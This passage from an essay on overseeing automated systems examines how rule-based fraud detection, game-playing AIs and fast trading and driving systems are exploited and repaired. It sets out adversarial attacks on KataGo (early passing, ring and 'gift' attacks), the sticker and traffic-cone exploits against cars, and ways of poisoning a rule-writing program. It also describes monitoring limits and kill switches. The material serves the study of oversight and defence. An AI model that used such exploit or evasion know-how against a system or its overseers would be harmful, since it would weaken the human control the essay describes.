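Aparício and colleagues, who worked at the fraud detection company Feedzai, wrote software that takes these interactions into account. It replays past payments with different combinations of rules switched on and searches for a smaller set that performs about as well. They tested it on six months of payments at two online merchants. At the first, it switched off about half of nearly 200 rules while keeping at least 95 percent of the original hit rate. At the second, it switched off about 80 percent of the rules without raising the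 false alarm rate. Changing the rules' priorities brought no improvement at either merchant.

These results show that many rules were redundant, but they don't necessarily show that the rules had decayed. A set chosen from the early months still did well in later ones, so some of the discarded rules may never have added anything. Aparício and colleagues also tested the smaller sets only on past payments, so fraudsters had no chance to react to them.

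The test also favours rules for attacks that are happening now. A rule that catches a type of fraud occurring in one month out of ten will look useless in 73 percent of three-month tests, and the software will then recommend switching it off. This could matter, since ten of Teuwen and Zambon's 42 incidents came to light only through rules that nobody had updated for more than two years. One of these rules, dating from 2014, targeted a family of malicious software named Zeus but caught a different infection that used a similar method.

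Rules less than a week old also helped to detect seven of the 42 incidents, and in four cases no other rule did. A team that updated its rules monthly would probably have missed some of those four, and a team that deleted all rules older than two years would have missed the ten. The numbers are small, and they cover only incidents that someone detected. The team believes that it missed none, but both the team and its customers might have failed to notice a successful intruder.

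An organisation can leave old rules running instead of deleting them. If it gives them the harmless action from Twitter's example, they record matches without sending alerts or declining anything. This takes some computing power but no analyst's time. If a rule's matches suddenly increase, an analyst can restore its alerts or declines within minutes.

Rules that decline payments are the hardest to check. When a rule blocks a payment, no cardholder disputes it, so the bank doesn't find out whether it was fraud. For this reason, Aparício and colleagues didn't try to improve the decline rules at Feedzai's first merchant, where there were about 14 times as many automatic declines as confirmed frauds.

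The remedy is to exempt a small random share of cases from the rule, as Facebook did with its holdout group. Suppose a bank's rule declines 500 payments a day. If the bank lets 2 percent of them through for a month, it will have 300 known outcomes once the disputes arrive, enough to estimate the share that is fraud to within about six percentage points. If payments average $80 and half turn out to be fraud, this costs about $12,000. The bank can spend less by letting through only small payments, but it will learn nothing about large ones.

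### Software that proposes rules

Software has begun to take over parts of the analyst's work, and it does some of them, such as choosing among existing rules, better than others. At the first merchant, Aparício and colleagues' program evaluated about 250,000 combinations of rules, which no person could do. But people had to set its goals. At the first merchant they gave equal weight to using fewer rules and raising fewer alerts, while at the second they gave nearly all the weight to catching more fraud. They could also make some rules compulsory for business reasons.

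Finding badly written rules is harder. Teuwen and Zambon trained a program on 182 rules they had labelled by hand to find departures from their design advice. Its reports were correct 74 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the type of problem. But it found only 43 percent of the rules that looked for a sign of attack in too specific a place, and 62 percent of those that described the sign too narrowly. A person had to rewrite the rules it identified.

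PhishLumos, the 2025 program discussed earlier, goes furthest by writing the rules itself. An analyst still has to decide whether those rules are safe to enforce. If a program proposed one rule a minute, it would produce 480 in an eight-hour shift. An analyst who needed ten minutes to check each one would get through 48, leaving a backlog of rules instead of payments.

Automatic tests on past traffic would remove many bad proposals. Analysts could then concentrate on rules with severe actions and let the software deploy the milder ones. They would still have to recognise innocent explanations that the data don't contain, like the pilot's travels.

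Attackers could also try to manipulate a program that writes rules. A spammer could fill thousands of fake profiles with links to a charity's shop, hoping that the program would block the charity or that staff would stop trusting the program's proposals. An analyst would probably recognise the charity's name. The test on past traffic would also reveal the mistake if honest users had already linked to the shop, but it would miss the mistake if the shop had opened that morning.

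## Repairing the system between rounds

A patch to the system itself usually has to wait until a game, a day or a whole season is over. The exploiter keeps whatever they won in the meantime and can come back to test the repair. Four game-playing systems have been patched this way, with very different results.

### Deep Blue: small changes between games

The rules let IBM's team change Deep Blue between games in both of its matches with Kasparov, but in February 1996 the team made no changes. Kasparov lost the first game, changed his style of play and won the match 4–2. Murray Campbell, the team's best chess player, told an interviewer three weeks later, "We can patch holes. We didn't do that, but we are allowed to." He explained in Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* (1996) that nobody could test a change thoroughly in so short a time. Deep Blue searched on many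 processors at once, so it might choose a different move when given the same position again, and one good game after a change therefore proved very little.

The main repairs came in the 15 months before the rematch. Campbell describes the routine in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006). The grandmaster Joel Benjamin played against the machine every day and sent notes on suspicious moves, including moves the machine had only considered for a moment. Campbell then had to work out whether the fault lay in the search, the way the machine valued positions, or Benjamin's judgement. He adjusted the values and occasionally reran a large set of test positions to check that nothing else had broken. He calls the process very slow and very painful. Sometimes the team investigated an ugly move as a bug and found that every alternative was worse, so changing it would have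 weakened the machine.

Accounts of the changes during the 1997 match are second-hand. In an online discussion group, brucemo (1997) described attending a lecture in which Campbell said the team had made changes after losing game 1 and installed them before game 3. In later games they slightly raised the machine's values for king safety. A forum thread, *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, quotes a book in which Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, says a colleague had fixed the bug behind the machine's last move in game 1.

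These changes were adjustments to numbers, and the hardware allowed little else. Deep Blue's designers had built about 8,000 patterns into its chips. Between games the team could change how much a pattern counted, but if Kasparov had found an idea that no pattern described, they could only have tried to approximate it in software.

Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½. In *25 Years Ago Today* (AI Business, 2022), Campbell said Kasparov couldn't use the same tricks as in 1996. He credits the machine's doubled speed and the much greater chess knowledge in its hardware, both of which were in place before the match. He also thinks Kasparov chose a particularly poor opening in the last game, which lasted only 19 moves. The small repairs may have helped, but six games are too few to tell, and IBM retired the machine within months, before anyone could look for new weaknesses.

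### Libratus: repairs every night

In January 2017 Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands against four professionals over 20 days. It had worked out its strategy beforehand for a limited number of bet sizes, because covering every possible bet would have taken too much computing. When a professional bet some other amount early in a hand, Libratus rounded it to a nearby size that its strategy covered. A player who found an amount that it rounded badly could keep betting that amount. The professionals compared notes each evening to find such gaps.

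Libratus had its own overnight repair process. Software picked out the gaps that mattered most, judging by the bets the professionals had made, and a supercomputer worked out proper responses to about three of them a night. Libratus finished ahead by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, a very large margin in this form of poker. We can't tell from that margin how much the repairs contributed, since nobody played the same match without them.

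The professionals' bets in effect guided which weaknesses Libratus repaired, but it didn't learn its responses from their play. For each new bet size, it calculated a strategy meant to be hard for any opponent to beat. A professional who returned to the same bet the next day therefore met a response that didn't depend on how he had played it before. He could still look for another amount, but fairly few bet sizes are worth trying, and each repair left one fewer.

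### Dota 2: the public finds the tricks

OpenAI's programs for the video game Dota 2 met far more opponents. In August 2017 a program for the one-against-one version beat a leading professional on stage, and OpenAI then let the public play against it. Some players found tricks that worked repeatedly. One was to lure the program's computer-controlled soldiers into chasing the player around the map while the player's own soldiers wore down the tower that the program had to defend. The program had practised against copies of itself, so it had presumably never seen anyone do this.

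OpenAI had already made a quick repair that month. A professional won a game after buying an unusual item early, and the company added that purchase to the program's training. It could have tried the same with the soldiers, but it moved on to the full game between teams of five.

In April 2019 the five-player system, OpenAI Five, played the public for four days and won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games. Its 42 losses were to 29 teams, so at least one team beat it more than once. If a few teams had found a dependable way to win, an overseer who looked only at the overall win rate would have missed it. The experiment was too short to show whether such a method would have spread or whether retraining would have removed it.

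### KataGo: one patch that held and several that didn't

KataGo is the best test case for repair because the same researchers attacked it again after each patch. Wang and colleagues fixed the early-passing exploit with a rule that lets the program pass only when its remaining legal moves all lie in territory it would keep even if it passed on every turn. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games. The patched version was slightly weaker, winning about 46 percent of its games against the unpatched one.

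This patch held because it covers every way of luring KataGo into passing early, including ways nobody has tried. But the team then trained a new attacker against the patched program and found the cyclic attack, which took about 110 times as much computing as the passing trick and did far more damage.

The ring attack exploits a mistake in how KataGo judges positions. KataGo's developer, David Wu, tackled it with *adversarial training*, in which a system practises on the cases that defeat it. From mid-December 2022, 0.08 percent of KataGo's practice games against itself began from hand-written positions in which the attack was already under way. The share was small so that the program would stay strong in ordinary games. As Go players online found other kinds of ring, Wu added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

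The repair looked complete by May 2023, when the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network searching only 32 positions a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against patched networks, and it won 47 percent of 400 games against a network searching 4,096 positions a move. Tseng and colleagues did the same with later networks. The last column of the table shows how much more training each new attacker needed, in days on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor.

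| KataGo network | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Additional training |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | A slightly different ring | 47% at 4,096 visits | 1,155 days |
| December 2023 | A ring with a new shape inside | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 1,098 days |
| December 2023 | The "gift" attack | 91% at 512 visits | 1,701 days |
| May 2024 | A bigger ring | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 293 days |

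An attacker with 100 of these processors could finish in under two weeks what would take one processor 1,155 days, whereas Wu's patch had been in training for five months. The May 2024 network had also trained on positions from the two attacks that beat its predecessor, yet the bigger ring attack needed less additional training than any other. The attackers had built it on the 2023 ring attack, which gave them a head start.

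The patches helped somewhat, since none of the later ring attacks won as often as the original attacker had against the unpatched network. Wang and colleagues think that with much more adversarial training, finding an attack would plausibly take too much compute.

### The gift

The gift attack exploits a different kind of mistake. KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back. But the rules it plays under forbid any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board, and the attacker sets up the game so that this rule blocks the recapture. A group of the attacker's stones that should have died then survives.

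*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the team's website, describes one such game. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 percent. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless, and kept offering them. From move 263, another such offer would have saved a whole enemy group, and KataGo made one at move 344. It stayed ahead until move 366, when it made the same mistake on the other side of the board and lost the lead for good.

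An overseer watching this game would have had an unusually long warning, because more than 130 moves passed between the first pointless offer and the first one that did damage. But they would have needed to see why an apparently harmless habit was dangerous. The defence is easy, since a person wouldn't offer the stones.

One of the network's inputs marks every point where this rule forbids a move, but this didn't ensure that the network accounted for the consequence a few moves ahead. The gift attack works much less well when KataGo searches more positions.

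### Examples and concepts

Tseng and colleagues also tried to train KataGo until no new ring attacks remained. They trained an attacker against KataGo, trained KataGo to resist it, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. After training against an attacker, KataGo usually won more than 95 percent of its games against it, but rarely all of them.

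The final attacker nevertheless won 42 percent of its games against the final network at 65,536 visits. It had used about a quarter as much computing as the whole defence. Tseng and colleagues then trained a separate attacker, which had taken no part in the nine rounds, with less than 5 percent of the defence's computing. It also used a ring, and it won 81 percent of its games at 512 visits.

The repair also weakened the network in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the original network won 66 percent of its games against the version produced by nine rounds of repair. A developer who cares mostly about strength against ordinary opponents would have good reason to refuse that patch, which helps to explain why Wu used such a small share of ring positions.

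An amateur who knows the ring can also deal with its variations. The networks had practised on large numbers of such positions, but they didn't reliably apply what they learned from one variation to the next. In that sense, they mostly learned the examples they were shown and not the concept that the amateurs learned.

There is some evidence of wider learning. When Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal signals in a position with a ring and in the same position with the ring broken, a few signals differed sharply. Adversarial training had changed these same signals in a similar way, which suggests that the network had adjusted how it handles rings in general, though not by enough. The separate attacker that won 81 percent of games at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096, so the repaired network could often find the right response to an unfamiliar ring when it could search longer.

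Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten an unpatched KataGo bot almost every time, found the patched program harder to beat too. He failed more than 20 times before beating the December 2023 network with one of the new rings, at 512 visits. He won by disguising the decisive threat as an ordinary capture. But with the bigger ring he won on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. That network had trained on rings for a year, but not on this kind.

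A team should therefore test a repair against new attacks as well as the old one. Replaying the old attack is necessary because a change can fail outright. Deep Blue's test positions served a similar purpose for mistakes the team already knew about. But a win rate of 0 out of 50 for the old attacker is almost no evidence of how the next one will do. A useful test means paying someone to attack the repaired system, which is expensive. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

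Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks with less computation, and training a program against a wide variety of opponents instead of only itself. They also suggest updating the defence while the attacker is still learning. This would shorten the wait between rounds but also give an attacker a chance to influence what the system learns.

### When repair is enough

The cases differ in what the exploiter found and in how widely the repair applied:

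| System | What opponents found | Time to repair | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Weaknesses that Kasparov probed over six games | Days | Nobody tested it for long |
| Libratus | Bet sizes it had not prepared for | One night | Apparently, for those bets |
| Dota 2, one against one | Luring away its soldiers | OpenAI moved on to another version | Unknown |
| KataGo, early passing | A way to end the game too soon | One hand-written rule | Yes, in 1,000 games |
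| KataGo, the ring | A shape it misjudges | Months | Against the old attacker, but not against new ones |

Repair between rounds works well when there are many rounds and little can be lost in any one of them. Suppose a poker program would win 900 big blinds a day if nobody found a gap in its play, and that its opponents find one new gap every day, each of which costs the program 120 big blinds a day while it stays open. With repairs every night, the gaps cost 2,400 over 20 days and the program finishes 15,600 ahead. Without repairs, the gaps accumulate and cost it 120 on the first day, 240 on the second and 2,400 on the last, or 25,200 in all, and the program finishes 7,200 behind.

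The same approach is much riskier in a short match. Deep Blue won its rematch by a single point, so Kasparov would have won by the same score if one of Deep Blue's wins had been a loss. A team in that position can perhaps lose one game, learn from it, and still win the match.

When a single loss is irreversible, repair comes too late, because the owner learns of the flaw only from the loss. The maker of a driverless car can retrain it after a fatal crash, which may protect other people but not the person who died. The only way to avoid this is for the first loss to happen in a test. Wang and colleagues did this for Go by attacking a copy of the program in private, and a company can do the same for a car or a payment system, as long as its testers find the exploit before anyone else does.

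The number of rounds also depends on how many copies of the system are running. If 1,000 copies play at once and somebody publishes a trick in the morning, an overnight repair arrives after at least 1,000 games, and possibly many more.

When repair takes months, as it did with the ring, the owner can withdraw the system in the meantime, add a rule, or have an overseer watch for the known trick. Dismissing that overseer once the patch arrives would be a mistake, since the patch may not work against the next kind of ring.

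## When the system acts faster than people can

An overnight patch can't help a firm that loses everything within an hour. Machines in trading, driving and computer security act in fractions of a second, but the damage can take minutes or hours to build up. Human oversight may therefore still work in these fields, though many people conclude that it is hopeless. In several of the best-known cases, nobody was exploiting the system.

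| Case | Cause | How quickly the harm developed | How quickly people could or did respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car hands control to its driver | The system reaches its limits | Seconds | About 3 seconds to take over, up to 40 to steer steadily |
| Navinder Sarao's fake orders, 2010–2015 | Exploitation | About 7 minutes each time | Nearly five years until the authorities charged him |
| Flash crash, May 2010 | Feedback between programs, with some exploitation | 13 minutes | Nobody stopped the selling program |
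| Network intrusions, 2025 | Exploitation, usually of ordinary software or stolen passwords | 29 minutes on average before the intruder spread | One common target was an hour |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | Malfunction | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| San Francisco blackout, December 2025 | Overload | Hours | Hours |
| Traffic cones on driverless cars, 2023 | Exploitation | Immediately | Seconds to recognise, much longer to fix |

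### Fake orders and the flash crash

Navinder Sarao, a lone trader in London, exploited other people's trading programs for about five years. He traded the E-mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The exchange publishes an *order book*, which shows how many contracts people are offering to buy or sell at each price. Many programs read it, and when offers to sell far outnumber offers to buy, they may predict a fall in price and sell.

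Sarao's program placed four to six very large sell orders, priced just high enough that nobody was likely to accept them. Other traders reacted by selling, the price fell, and Sarao bought at the lower price. He then cancelled his large orders, a trick called *spoofing*. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), Sarao admitted to turning on the program 3,653 times. When the price changed, the program moved all his fake orders in half a second on average. Only 90 of its 19,888 orders led to even a partial trade. The program earned him at least $9.7 million.

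Nobody supervising the victims' programs could have judged each trade in that time. But speed wasn't the main obstacle, because Sarao left his program on for about seven minutes at a time and some 426 hours in all. The victims couldn't see who was behind the orders, because the order book shows only the total at each price. The price also moved on average by little more than its smallest possible step, which is easy to mistake for ordinary fluctuation.

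The exchange could see more, since it knew who had placed each order. According to the US criminal complaint, it wrote to Sarao on 6 May 2010 that it expected orders entered before the market opened to be in good faith. He carried on until his arrest in April 2015. The CFTC (2016), the US futures regulator, reported that he later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. He was sentenced to a year of home detention because he had helped the government identify other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

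The flash crash happened on the same day as the exchange's letter. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a fund manager's program began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, first bought these contracts and then sold them, largely to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Broad share indexes fell more than 5 percent in five minutes, according to Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*.

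At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. It does this when the next trade would set off a cascade of *stop-loss orders*, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. During the pause, selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared, and prices stabilised when trading resumed, according to the official report quoted by Mother Jones (2010). The indexes regained almost all their losses in the next 90 seconds.

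One event can't show whether prices would have recovered without the pause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee concluded the pause had worked well, but thought five seconds might be too short after major news. Few people could have worked out what was happening in five seconds, so programs probably placed most of the new buy orders. The fund's own program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, so its operators had 19 minutes in which they could have switched it off.

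It is unclear how much of the crash was due to exploitation. The New York Times read the official report of September 2010 as ruling out market manipulation. Six years later, Sarao admitted that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book. For more than two hours on the day of the crash, his program's fake orders made up 20 to 29 percent of all offers to sell. He switched the program off about five minutes before the pause, though he kept placing other fake orders until about the time the pause began.

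### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares, lost money on 1 August 2012 because of a malfunction. A technician had installed new code on seven of eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and orders meant for the new code activated it. The function no longer tracked how many shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders.

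According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), 212 customer orders became more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Nobody could have reviewed nearly 1,500 trades a second, but the staff had other chances to limit the damage. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 emails naming the disused function, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff rarely read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders, and their monitoring screen didn't show it.

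The staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then developed the same fault.

Knight built up unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, or $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, an automatic check would have been triggered at the $2 million limit in about a second. Someone with an off switch could also have prevented most of the loss. If the loss had grown at a steady rate, disconnecting the system after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. But Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its staff spent the whole time trying to diagnose the problem.

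### Retaking control of a car

A driver who has to take over from a self-driving car has only seconds. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took over in 2.7 seconds on average. At 67 miles an hour, a car travels about 80 metres in that time. In a 2017 simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers who could take over at their own pace took a median of 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 if they had been reading, and the slowest took almost 26.

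Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over from an automated car. A UN regulation on automated lane-keeping gives drivers at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. That is enough time for most people to take over, but not to regain full control.

These times also depend on the car alerting the driver. During an exploit it may give no alert, because the software doesn't detect a problem. In 2019 researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab put three small stickers on a road surface, and a Tesla's lane-keeping software steered towards the oncoming lane. A driver would have had to notice the drift without an alert.

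### Cones and a blackout in San Francisco

Robotaxis have no driver to take over, so the companies that run them employ remote staff who can guide a car when its software can't determine what to do. In July 2023, protesters from the group Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis in San Francisco. Each car stopped until somebody removed the cone. The protesters wanted to draw attention to an upcoming state vote on whether the companies could expand.

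Anyone could repeat this exploit in a few seconds. A remote worker could probably recognise it from the car's cameras but couldn't remove the cone, so faster detection wouldn't have helped.

San Francisco officials said in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) that Cruise cars' unexpected stops had lasted from minutes to hours. They argued that communicating with a driver through eye contact, gestures and conversation is much faster than contacting a company's remote staff.

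Requests for human help can pile up even when no one is exploiting the system. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

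City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Emergency services also had trouble reaching the company. Dispatchers called its hotline 31 times (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*), and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes (KQED, 2026, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*).

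Remote staff can normally serve many cars because the cars need help at different times. Suppose each of 1,000 cars requests help once every five hours, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. Two people can handle the 200 requests an hour. If a blackout makes every car request help every ten minutes, the 6,000 requests an hour would keep 50 people busy without a break. Stalled cars can also block one another. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, suggested in a post for Stanford CIS that staff may have to free some cars before others, which is difficult if they treat each car separately.

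The overload took hours to develop. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told city supervisors that the cars had coped with the early stages but sent more and more requests in the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that Waymo was still saying at 4 p.m. that it was serving the city. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. An automatic pause triggered by the length of the request queue might have come sooner.

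Experts disagreed with the company about the remedy. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software one. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote staff. Waymo instead gave its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should mean fewer questions for remote staff, but it removes some human checks in unusual conditions.

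Waymo's cars have caused similar trouble since. They contributed to gridlock on 4 July 2026, and the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*). In November 2026 the company paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

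### How fast intruders spread

Intruders on a computer network usually start with one machine and then move to others. The security company CrowdStrike calls the time between these steps the *breakout time*. It put the average for criminal intrusions at 62 minutes in 2023, 48 in 2024 and 29 in 2025. The fastest in 2025 took 27 seconds.

In 2018 CrowdStrike advised companies to detect an intruder within 1 minute, investigate within 10 and remove them within 60. The average breakout time it measured, meaning the time an intruder takes to spread beyond the first compromised machine, was then almost two hours. In 2025 a team that took the full hour would have finished about half an hour after the average intruder had spread.

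CrowdStrike and Mandiant both sell security services, so they benefit if customers think intruders are fast. CrowdStrike's figures come from intrusions it observed, which may not be typical. Mandiant's 22-second figure measures the hand-off from one criminal group to another, so it isn't directly comparable with CrowdStrike's. Neither figure measures how soon a victim suffers serious damage. An intruder who spreads in half an hour may need days to find and copy valuable files, so an overseer who misses the first deadline can still prevent some of the harm.

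### How automatic pauses buy time

An *automatic pause* is a halt, delay or fallback that a machine triggers without waiting for a person. It limits the damage while people find out what is happening.

| Type | What it does | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Trading halt | Stops trading when the price moves too far | Five seconds for the E-mini in 2010, usually at least five minutes for a US share today |
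| Automatic kill switch | Cancels a firm's orders and blocks new ones when it passes a limit | Usually until staff restart the system |
| Rate limit | Caps the number of actions per minute | As long as the cap applies |
| Payment hold | Delays a suspicious payment | Up to several business days |
| Safe fallback | Makes a car slow down, pull over or stop | Until the car or a person resolves the problem |

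A rate limit slows losses without stopping the system. If Knight had capped its orders at a hundredth of the pace they reached, it would have lost about $4.6 million during its 45-minute search, although a cap that tight might have delayed legitimate orders too. A person can also press a kill switch, but the firm keeps losing money until somebody does.

The EU has required several of these measures since 2018. Firms that use algorithmic trading must monitor it in real time, generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event, and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately. If an alert had reached Knight's staff in five seconds and somebody had disconnected the system a minute later, Knight would have lost about $11 million at the average rate.

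The EU also requires firms to limit how many times a strategy can trade. When a strategy reaches the limit, the software must shut it down until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The manual restart is important because an exploiter can wait for an automatic one. If a program stops after losing $100,000, restarts itself five minutes later and loses the next $100,000 almost at once, it can lose about $1.2 million an hour despite the stops.

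UK law gives banks much longer. Since October 2024, a bank that has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud may delay a domestic payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. It must establish its suspicion by the end of the next business day, which was previously the general deadline for completing or refusing a payment. It must use the extra time to contact the customer or someone else who can help, and must tell the customer about the delay and what they need to do. An analyst who needs 35 minutes to check a transfer therefore has time, provided the bank's software holds the payment first.

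This doesn't help if the customer insists the payment is genuine, as people often do when a fraudster has told them what to say.

### What a pause costs

Most people affected by a pause may be honest. Suppose a bank handles a million transfers a day, including 100 frauds averaging £2,000. Its software holds 70 of the frauds and 0.1 percent of the honest transfers. The bank could save up to £140,000 a day, but it would delay about 1,000 honest customers. The holds are worthwhile if the average delay does less than £140 of harm. Delaying a birthday present probably does less harm than that, but delaying the deposit on a house probably does more.

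A pause can also cause problems elsewhere. On the day of the flash crash, many firms' programs stopped trading to protect themselves, and some shares then had almost no buyers. According to the official lessons reprinted in Misunderstood Finance (2010), such pauses give each firm time to reassess but can cause a crisis if many firms withdraw at once. Some shares fell to a single cent, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The two agencies also considered whether slower trading on the New York Stock Exchange had worsened the fall by sending orders to other exchanges. Others argued that the slowdown had given buyers time to return.

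Regulators responded with trading pauses for individual shares, which Schapiro (2010), then head of the SEC, described to the Senate soon after the crash. But on 24 August 2015, exchanges halted 471 shares and funds a total of 1,278 times, and halting shares made it harder for traders to value the funds that held them.

Attackers can trigger a pause on purpose, as the cone protesters did. If a website locks an account after five wrong passwords, anyone who knows the username can lock out its owner. A tighter limit gives more protection against theft but makes this kind of attack easier. A company can reduce the problem by slowing only the computer that is guessing, but attackers often have thousands.

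Stopping can also be dangerous, so "when in doubt, stop" is not always a safe rule. A car that stops on a motorway can cause a crash. Waymo told state officials that its stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" during the blackout, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that the company and city officials agreed that they relied too much on emergency crews to move disabled cars.

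After a crash, pulling over can be worse than staying put. In October 2023 a car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had misjudged the collision, and pulling over would have been sensible after a different kind of crash.

Defensive software that acts on many machines at once can also damage many at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but that didn't restart the computers that had already crashed. CrowdStrike could have limited the damage by sending the update to a few machines first, though the others would have waited a little longer for the new protection.

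### Does speed rule out human oversight?

People cannot judge every action of a system this fast. But most of the disasters above developed much more slowly than the system acted, and the staff had missed earlier signs or lacked a way to stop the system. Knight alone does not show that people are too slow, because the 97 emails went unread and nobody had connected the limit.

People can also decide beforehand how much a system may lose or do before it stops. This works even if they don't know the exploit. A limit on total losses would stop a trading program whether a trickster was exploiting it or its server was faulty. A rule against large cancelled orders would stop only some forms of spoofing and do nothing about faulty code.

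Limits on losses are weak against slow exploitation. Sarao earned about $2,650 each time he used his program, and the losses were spread over many traders, so probably no single trader would have reached a sensible limit. But he had to repeat the trick thousands of times, which gave investigators a long record to examine. Because limits are most useful against fast losses, an organisation also needs later review to catch slow ones.

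Some harm happens too quickly for people to intervene. A self-driving car can kill someone in a single manoeuvre without first exceeding any limit on its behaviour. People can still decide where, when and how fast it may drive. In November 2026 California's regulator ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways after incidents in roadworks, citing an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Such restrictions can prevent the next accident, but only if the regulator learns about the problem before it kills someone.

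Review is most valuable when people can undo what happened. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the flash crash, which in effect gave people more time to intervene, but nobody can recall stolen data in the same way.

Review also has to look beyond the latest failure. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. The firm fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders, and ten months later one of them did.

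This evidence supports much of the case for autonomous systems. When there are only seconds to respond, a machine has to act first, and requiring human approval can make things worse, as it did in the blackout. Limits set by people also work only if software enforces them, and that software can have its own bugs or exploits. As Branwen rightly argues, a trading firm can't put a person in charge of every order and stay competitive. But Knight could have added an automatic limit and told its staff when to disconnect, and neither would have noticeably slowed trading.

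People can't use limits to steer a fast system towards a good decision. They can stop it, confine it or change it later, but between those interventions they depend on the decisions it makes. If the system has to keep operating during an attack, as the software that balances an electricity grid might, a pause may do more harm than the exploit, so the overseer needs another system ready to take over.
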